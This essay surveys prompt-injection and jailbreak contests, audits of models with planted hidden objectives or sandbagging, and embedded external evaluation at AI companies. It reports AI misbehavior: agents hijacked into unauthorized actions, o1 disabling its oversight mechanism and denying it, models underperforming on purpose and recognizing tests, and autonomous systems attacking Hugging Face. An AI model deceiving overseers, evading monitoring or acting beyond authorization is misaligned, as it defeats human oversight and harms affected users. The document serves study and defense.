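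Gray Swan has since become more careful. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public platform now offers only guardrailed versions of models. Unguarded models appear only in private contests, whose vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. A person must also steer each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that takes actions it shouldn't.

### The main contests so far

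The format became widely known in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. At an event there supported by the White House, more than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns trying to make eight language models misbehave. The models were chatbots, so a failure was usually a bad answer, such as a false claim or a leaked secret. The later contests mostly test agents, which can also fail by taking actions they shouldn't.

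Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the biggest of these competitions from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). They made every model fail on every type of target behavior. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct requests in 5.7 percent. The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one try per scenario, and in nearly all of them with 100 tries.

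Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was a narrower contest in which participants sent messages to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it take an action its user had not authorized. Each scenario had five defensive setups and two models, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3, so the contest tested defenses as much as models.

| | LLMail-Inject | 2025 agent challenge | IPI Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
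| Attempts | 461,640 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Prize money | $10,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per 1,000 attempts | $22 | $95 | $147 |
| Attacks released | All | Kept as a private benchmark | 95 |

Prize money doesn't seem to be the main draw, since the contest with the least prize money of the three attracted more people than the IPI Arena. The attempt counts are hard to compare because Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, while the LLMail-Inject total includes them. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports only 208,095 unique prompts, so more than half the submissions were repeats.

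The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which ended in June 2025, was closer to a research grant. Amazon chose ten university teams and gave each $250,000 and cloud credits. Five teams built coding assistants that were supposed to write secure code and refuse to help with malicious software, and the other five attacked them. Amazon also scored how useful the assistants were, so a team couldn't win by building one that refused everything. The challenge paid for students' time, which few other contests do, but it produced evidence about assistants built for a tournament, not products in use.

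### What the success rates measure

In the IPI Arena, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would need 139 tries for an even chance of hijacking Opus 4.5 and eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so its success rate in some of the others was well above the average.

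A headline success rate also depends heavily on what the organizers divide by, so a comparison of two contests based on their abstracts could easily be off by a factor of four. Across all models in the IPI Arena, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 attacks that participants thought good enough to submit. The paper on the 2025 challenge gives an overall success rate of 12.7 percent, but its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts work out to about 3.4 percent. The paper counts by session, and one session can presumably hold several attempts.

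The contests are most useful for comparing models. In the IPI Arena, each participant saw the models under random false names, so nobody could target a particular company's models, and most models were each tested by 130 to 160 people. Claude models were also the most robust in the 2025 challenge, which used different scenarios.

Even so, participants wrote different attacks for different models. To check whether this affected the ranking, Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45 percent, was no longer the least resistant, since Qwen3 VL reached 53 percent and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51 percent. The ranking therefore looks reliable at the top but much less so at the bottom.

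I also distrust the narrow margins of error. Dziemian and colleagues put the success rate for attacks on agents that use software tools at 4.82 percent, with an interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow appears to depend on counting each attempt as independent evidence, but a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer.

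Chance also affected the results, because the contest ran each attack only once. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

Rates in ordinary use are a different matter. For an agent that reads other people's text:

expected hijackings = items read × share containing an attack × success rate per attack

A contest estimates only the last term. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items, and attacks on it succeed 0.5 percent of the time. If one item in 10,000 contains an attack, the expected number of hijackings is 0.005. If one in 100 does, the expected number is 0.5, a hundred times higher. A company cannot learn which of these rates it faces from any amount of red teaming.

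Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attempt, because real attackers seldom see the whole conversation or know exactly which action to aim for. The testers' extra information does raise the rates, but the rates also average over beginners and experts, and a determined expert would do better than the average. The tests also left out the filters that protect many products, and most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the results apply mainly to models used without either.

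These figures also go out of date quickly. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American government's AI testing center, CAISI, argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. CAISI helped plan the analysis of the IPI Arena. Gray Swan had repeated the contest five times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

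### Failures that nobody set as a target

Automatic scoring works only if the organizer knows beforehand what counts as a failure. If an agent in the email scenario had done something alarming but unrelated to the deadline, the participant would have earned nothing for noticing it.

OpenAI tried a more open design in August 2025 with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights it had just released. It offered $500,000 for previously unreported vulnerabilities through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. According to the *Red‑Teaming Challenge* listing, teams could submit up to five distinct issues, each with a reproducible report. They were also supposed to describe how they found each issue and upload their findings as data.

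A jury of experts judged the entries. Durner writes in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that his honorable mention was partly for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse, apparently because it recognizes a test. An organizer would have had trouble writing an automatic check for that in advance. But a jury that can read hundreds of reports can't read hundreds of thousands of attempts, and its choices don't show how often a model fails.

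The contest also gave participants no new access, because anyone could already download gpt-oss-20b. The subsidy was the prize money and the judges' attention, which could still matter a great deal to an unknown researcher with a good finding.

In 2026, OpenAI and Google went back to automatic scoring in a Kaggle contest they hosted with the engineering association IEEE. *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, an account by the participant pilkwangkim, gives a main prize pool of $240,000 and a final entry deadline of September 6. Entrants submitted a program that searches for attacks. The contest software, *JED*, replays each attack from a clean start and scores only the replay, not the entrant's own record of what happened. This reduces much of the effect of luck in one-off successes. But the software detects only four kinds of harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting a protected file.

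### What later researchers did with the LLMail-Inject data

Because Microsoft released every submission to LLMail-Inject, other researchers could test defenses against hundreds of thousands of human-written attacks without recruiting anyone. *CourtGuard* (2025) used a random sample of 5,000, drawn proportionally from each phase of the contest, to test how well a detector that runs on the user's own computer recognizes prompt injections. The full collection has many repeats, so attacks that participants sent repeatedly were more likely to be selected.

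*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) built matched pairs from the same data, because its defense compares numerical representations of a suspicious prompt and a clean one. The researchers removed duplicates, kept only English prompts that contained the word "system", and generated a harmless counterpart for each. This filter kept the prompts most relevant to one kind of attack and dropped many others. The two studies therefore tested their detectors on quite different material despite sharing a source, so their scores can't be compared.

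*CourtGuard* describes the attacks as "real-world". Real people wrote them, but they were playing a game against an invented inbox, with a known goal and unlimited attempts. A criminal who worries about getting caught may write different attacks.

The 95 attacks released from the IPI Arena need even more care, because Dziemian and colleagues chose ones that had worked against Qwen but failed on every closed model. Any of those closed models would therefore look almost perfectly secure if tested on them. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, warns that the attacks are not a representative sample. It used 89 of them to compare its model with a small Qwen model, and also ran versions with the attack removed. In one scenario, both models took the "harmful" action even without an attack. After dropping that scenario, the report counted matches with the target action in 13 of 88 cases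 for its own model and six for Qwen.

Releasing only weak attacks makes it harder for criminals to copy the strong ones, but it leaves independent researchers with the least informative part of the data, though Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark for others on request. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything.

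### What prizes reward

The 2025 challenge paid for the most successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model in a given scenario. It also rewarded newcomers and people who found models refusing harmless requests. Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8 percent of participants, an average of just under $1,070 each. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. The prize money averaged about $86 per participant, almost the same as in the IPI Arena, and participants can't plan on that income.

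Paying for quantity encourages people to find one trick and apply it everywhere. This is useful for showing that a weakness is widespread, but it is a poor way to find unusual weaknesses, because a participant who spends a week on something obscure falls behind on the leaderboard. LLMail-Inject, by contrast, gave teams bonus points for solving levels that few others had solved, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025).

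Few contests pay much for explanations. The 2026 Kaggle contest offered two awards of $2,500 for written accounts of methods and findings, about 2 percent of what it offered for the attacks. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed to entries on November 30, asked for programs that predict whether an AI system will answer a question correctly. It rewarded academics' interests more directly by offering every team authorship of the resulting paper. The ten best teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

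### Who chooses the systems

The companies that pay for a contest often help design it. Anthropic proposed the IPI Arena, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Reflection AI sponsors IPI Black and developed one of the models in it. Gray Swan also depends on these companies, since it tests models for them before release. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises products that protect customers from prompt injection, so the company benefits commercially when a contest shows that prompt injection works.

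None of this means that the organizers rigged the results. The false names and programmed checks would make that difficult, and the sponsors' models failed in public. The sponsors also could not keep rivals out, because an organizer can enter any model with open weights or a public API. The IPI Arena included models from xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Developers have more control over access to systems that only they can supply, such as an unreleased model or a version without its filters. A company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse access. OpenAI and Google hosted the 2026 Kaggle contest, but its targets were models from their open gpt-oss and Gemma families, not their flagship models.

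An outside group can also attack the systems itself instead of running a contest. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions by trying to get them to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI could choose its own targets and didn't have to score attacks from hundreds of strangers, but its results depend on one team's ideas.

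## Experiments on what deeper access lets auditors find

Contests give every tester much the same access, so they can't show what testers would find with more. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argued that more access would make a large difference. They wrote that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers tend to miss rare failures, and that these auditors' results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. But the paper based its case on what individual techniques could do, rather than on a comparison of auditors who had different access to the same model.

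Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, made the more modest claim that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. They noted that it carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access and left open when auditors need more.

Researchers have since run experiments on this question, mostly by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the experimenters know the flaw, they can score the audit.

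### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known experiment is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues. They trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, the system that grades answers during training, even where the grading is wrong. For example, if the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the language model would add chocolate to dishes that didn't need it. They also trained the language model not to reveal this aim.

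Four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective or training then had three days to look for worrying behavior and explain its cause. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into odd behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can label.

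Four teams are too few to rule out chance. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the probability that it would be the API team was one in four. That team also had different people using different methods, so its failure may have been due to skill or tools rather than access. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which of the two they needed.

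### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and a team that already knows the answer can't repeat an audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. The project came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Its 56 models are all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation.

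The agent, a small Claude model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools and ran 896 audits with each, 16 per model.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
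| Having the model write the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of an automated behavior test | 30.9% |
| Five white-box tools, average | About 36% |

White-box access added almost nothing on average. It raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the 14 easiest models but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the 28 models trained hardest not to confess. One of the five tools, meant to push the model toward honesty, hurt results considerably by producing false confessions. The other four had an average success rate of about 39 percent.

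The helper made a difference of roughly 17 to 23 points with no change in access. This is a good reason to worry about the confounding in Marks's experiment, where teams chose their own methods.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested three families of models that keep a secret, such as the user's gender. In two of the three families, methods that supply the start of a message uncovered the secret more than 90 percent of the time. White-box tools also generally beat the simple baseline, but by a smaller margin. The three best methods are black-box because only text goes in and out, but an ordinary chat service may not allow them. The researchers describe having a model complete the user's message as a non-standard form of access. A developer could therefore give auditors some of the most useful access in these experiments without exposing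 any weights.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted hidden behavior, and an agent allowed ten guesses isn't penalized for nine wrong ones. In practice, a developer will soon stop listening to an auditor who reports nine problems in a harmless model.

### The UK institute's auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute counted false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests than they could (sandbagging). The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to mislead auditors. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

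In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they would have deployed, Cedar, was one of the two sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained each model they had time for on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. Cedar's score jumped, and the auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 percent. They also cleared one harmless model. But they changed their minds about the other sandbagger, which they had correctly suspected, so they judged only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin.

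Fine-tuning looks more useful than this score suggests. The auditors ran out of time to try it on the task where the second sandbagger was holding back, and a later check found that training on one example would have raised the model's score on that task by about 35 points. However, training also raised a harmless model's score by 10 points on one test, so an improvement isn't proof of sandbagging.

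The gain between phases doesn't measure the effect of access alone, because the same people had extra time with models they already knew. The first phase also wasn't a test of black-box access. The probes gave the right signal about Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on it.

### Seeing the training data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) looked at a narrower problem, whether an AI agent can tell if someone has fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of harmless cases raised a false alarm, an agent that could only question the models caught 1.4 percent of harmful cases, hardly better than guessing. An agent that could only read the training data caught 23.1 percent.

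The agent caught 56.2 percent of harmful cases when it had every tool, including one for running its own code. Without the code tool it caught 4.2 percent, although its overall ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones was the same. The difference probably depends on how the agent scored a few harmless cases, so the 56.2 percent figure is not very reliable. The advantage of training data over questioning is more convincing because it also appears in the overall ranking scores.

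### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal, Cen and Ho came closest to isolating the effect of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks as automatic auditors and varied each auditor's depth of access to the model, number of queries and size. Their lie-detection test used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each auditor by how often it would rank a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5.

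An auditor with 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90. With white-box access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations, so seeing that layer helped more than having 30 times as many conversations. With one layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of white-box access came from the first layer, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

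The other two tasks used classifiers with fewer than 900 parameters. In one, the auditor measured whether a classifier treats two groups differently. More queries helped a lot and deeper access hardly helped, as expected, since the answer depends only on the classifier's outputs. In the other, the developer might be passing off the response to one input as the response to another. An auditor who saw only the final prediction scored 0.50 however much data it had, and access to the hidden layers raised that score. A rule that gives every auditor the same access would therefore give some auditors more than their task requires and others less.

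The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie, extra access made detection worse. Auditors looking for an unfamiliar form of deception would probably get a score closer to 0.67.

### Which of the 2024 claims hold up

| Claim by Casper and colleagues | Evidence from these experiments |
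|---|---|
| Fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompting misses | Supported by the sandbagging games, with some false alarms |
| Training data helps auditors trace problems | Supported by the detection of harmful fine-tuning; consistent with Marks's result |
| Tools that read a model's internals help find problems | Mixed: large gains in lie detection, almost none on average in AuditBench |
| White-box access makes attacks stronger | Untested here |
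| Studying internals can help show that a flaw is absent | Untested |
| Code, documentation and internal test results improve audits | Untested |

The claim in their paper's title holds up better than some of the details. Black-box methods failed on the hidden objective and on Cedar, so they aren't sufficient for every audit. But auditors who could read a model's internals often did no better, so that access may not find what black-box methods miss.

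The jailbreak strings of Zou and colleagues are good evidence that gradients help attackers, but an auditor can compute gradients on an open model and get some of the benefit on a closed one. None of the experiments in this section gave attackers different levels of access to the same model and counted the jailbreaks each found.

The claim that deeper access can help show a model lacks a flaw may be the most important one still untested. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot that panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can find cases of pandering, but a clean result may only mean that the auditor asked the wrong questions. If no classifier could read the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. Regulators will often want this kind of assurance, but the experiments mostly test whether auditors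 can find a planted flaw.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be too easy to find with white-box tools, because narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools worked unrealistically well on one family of models, and the advantage shrank after the team mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

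In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on 61 models of about a billion parameters and 96 more that learned from them. They planted the same behavior by different training methods and matched how strongly the models showed it, but the tools still did far better on some models than on others. Models trained with the more realistic method were often harder to interpret. The type of flaw also affects how easily it is found. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent found planted racial bias in medical models more easily than gender bias, and gender bias more easily than age bias.

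Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied flaws that nobody had planted. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from the open model Gemma misstated the range of numbers a short function could return. With the function's two inputs renamed, 1 of 30 did. The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. Three white-box tools that had worked on planted flaws gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

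The result held with agents from three companies, so a weak auditor probably doesn't explain it. But Karvonen and colleagues told the agent which behavior to explain, whereas a real auditor first has to notice it. They also barred the agent from altering the model's activations, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to want white-box access.

Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. People trying to beat the auditors made the sandbagging models, whereas no one deliberately hides an accidental flaw. Training may also fail to instill some planted flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, with 14 billion parameters each, and only seven showed their behavior clearly enough to pass. Its fine-tuning method worked on all seven, which is encouraging for fine-tuning access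 but provides little evidence about fainter flaws.

These results may also not hold for the largest open models, which now have trillions of parameters. AuditBench's main models have 70 billion, and the largest in the lie-detection test had 72 billion. The benefit of access varied a lot even between models of similar size. In the lie-detection test, full access added 0.21 to the score on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model but 0.08 on Google's 27-billion-parameter one.

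The experiments are also less independent than they look, because Marks co-wrote the hidden-objective study, AuditBench, the sandbagging games study, and the Cywiński and Karvonen papers.

### A trial that would isolate access

A better trial would assign auditors to access levels at random and give them all the same time, compute and training. Marks's successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the trial would separate the two. A quarter of the audits would get only an API, a quarter an API and the training data, a quarter the weights, and a quarter both the weights and the training data. Teams would rotate through all four conditions, with a new model each time, so that a strong team wouldn't raise the results of only one condition. The tools for each condition would be chosen beforehand and kept fixed.

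The experiments should use some models with planted flaws, some with natural flaws, and some in which extensive testing has found no serious flaw. Karvonen and colleagues' method could supply natural flaws cheaply, since each investigation cost $1 to $2. Judges who don't know what access a team had would score its report and subtract points for false alarms.

The trial would need about 76 audits with the extra access and 76 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 35.5 to 58 percent, the largest rise in AuditBench. The same 152 audits could test both weights and training data, as long as the effect of one doesn't depend much on the other. If three people spent three days on each audit, at the $800 a day assumed earlier, staff would cost about $1.1 million. Repeated audits by the same team aren't fully independent, so the trial would need more than 152.

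An experiment would need about 860 audits in each group to detect a gain as small as the one white-box tools gave on AuditBench's easiest models. Only AI agents could realistically do that many audits, perhaps with a smaller human trial to check whether people benefit from the same kinds of access.

Researchers can run most of this trial without a company's permission by using an open-weight model and withholding the weights from some of the auditors. To learn whether the results carry over to the strongest closed models, they would have to repeat part of the trial on one of them, which only its developer can allow.

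## Case reports from evaluators working inside AI companies

For several years, developers have let a few outside groups test closed models before release, usually briefly and through an API. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given independent evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4 launched in 2023.

At first, evaluators could see little beyond the model's answers. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes how the group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 before its release and published its own paper on the results. In one test, o1 switched off a mechanism meant to oversee it and then denied it. Apollo couldn't read the raw chain of thought, so it asked the model to summarize its reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that these summaries might not match the real reasoning, which is a serious weakness when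 the model has just given a false account.

Access improved in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs had tested its models. Outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (snapshots saved during development) and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI also shared some of its own test results. Biology and cybersecurity testers could compare the model with and without its safeguards, and several groups could read the raw chain of thought.

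The tests were still short, and the models were getting better at recognizing them. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in that time Apollo Research found evidence that a snapshot of the model deliberately underperformed and strong signs that it knew when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better then than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it normally behaves than it used to be.

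Companies also began to share their records with outside evaluators. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage their users or the company. Anthropic had given METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) later found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

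The broadest exercise of this kind came in May 2026. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, by backlist, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and study non-public evidence about AI agents that might cause harm inside the companies. METR gave each company a private report.

### The Hugging Face attack and the September pledges

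In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The attack became the main argument for moving outside evaluators into AI companies. Apollo Research pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the incident arose long before there was a finished model to test. A dangerous model could also do its worst damage inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Its success would depend partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine through an API.

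This is a good argument against relying on tests of finished models. It doesn't show that an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator working inside the company, would have caught the attack. The assessor would have had to be looking at the right system at the right time. Apollo was also taking steps to become an embedded assessor, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to pledge "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators such as METR, in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,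 responded with the same promise on September 12.

On September 29, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring an auditor to read selected documents.

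### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for this work.

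Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. For comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The Anthropic and Accenture money will presumably pay for much more than work inside Anthropic, but it could make Accenture a far larger evaluator than any of the nonprofits.

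On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four groups with quite different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo will look for signs of this in training, safety tests and internal use, and examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

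METR will begin by examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learned from scores for its performance. METR can choose what to look for in that run and design its own experiments. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

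The interpretability company Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. This is a notable change, since in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire plans to publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

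The table also includes an earlier METR assessment at Anthropic, which began a month before the pledges.

| Arrangement | Team | Duration | What the company opened | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, study of research speed | Equal to about 2.5 full-time people | August 12 to October 29 | Benchmark scores, training metrics, headcount and AI usage | About 15 interviews |
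| Accenture at Anthropic | Led by Faculty | Investment planned over five years | Models and safeguards for testing; many details unsettled in September | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Six people | Began by October 15 | Internal tools | Part of the promised "employee-like" access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI |
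| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Continuing collaboration | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | METR staff | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | None listed for the first assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce staff on site | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | A point of contact; no interviews in the published terms |

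These assessments are much larger than the pre-release tests. Six people working for four months provide about 510 person-days, compared with 60 in the earlier example of three evaluators over 20 days. Even Transluce's six weeks, minus the winter holidays, should exceed the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set. The information is also better, since training data and internal transcripts belong to the higher levels of their scale.

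### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Other critics object to the whole program. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

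Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thought the program was a plausible way to meet the White House Accord. But he argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He also noted that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

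The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI is also right that there are no industry standards, as Anthropic acknowledged in September, but even without them it is clear that employees can talk to colleagues without asking permission.

How much the restrictions matter depends on the task. METR can look for misbehavior in a training run by reading transcripts and running the checkpoints, so access to Slack might add little. Apollo wants to know whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. An engineer who notices a model doing something odd may mention it to a colleague long before it appears in a monitoring report. If that engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo could easily miss the best available lead.

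Anthropic's wording is more generous, but there is little public evidence yet of what its embedded team can see. Gyges argues that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic in any case, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. This is a fair objection to the comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal authority. It applies less to embedded assessment as research, because METR can learn and publish important things without the power to stop anything.

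### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most important published result so far comes from METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If each model substantially helps build the next one, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than developers and governments expect.

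METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared two growth rates:

acceleration = growth in AECI since October 2025 ÷ growth in AECI from March 2024 to October 2025

An outsider could attempt this with public scores. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released and the dates when most employees got access to them, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these extra models made the speedup look more like a lasting shift than a one-off jump.

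Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

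The 95 percent interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave the range from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well.

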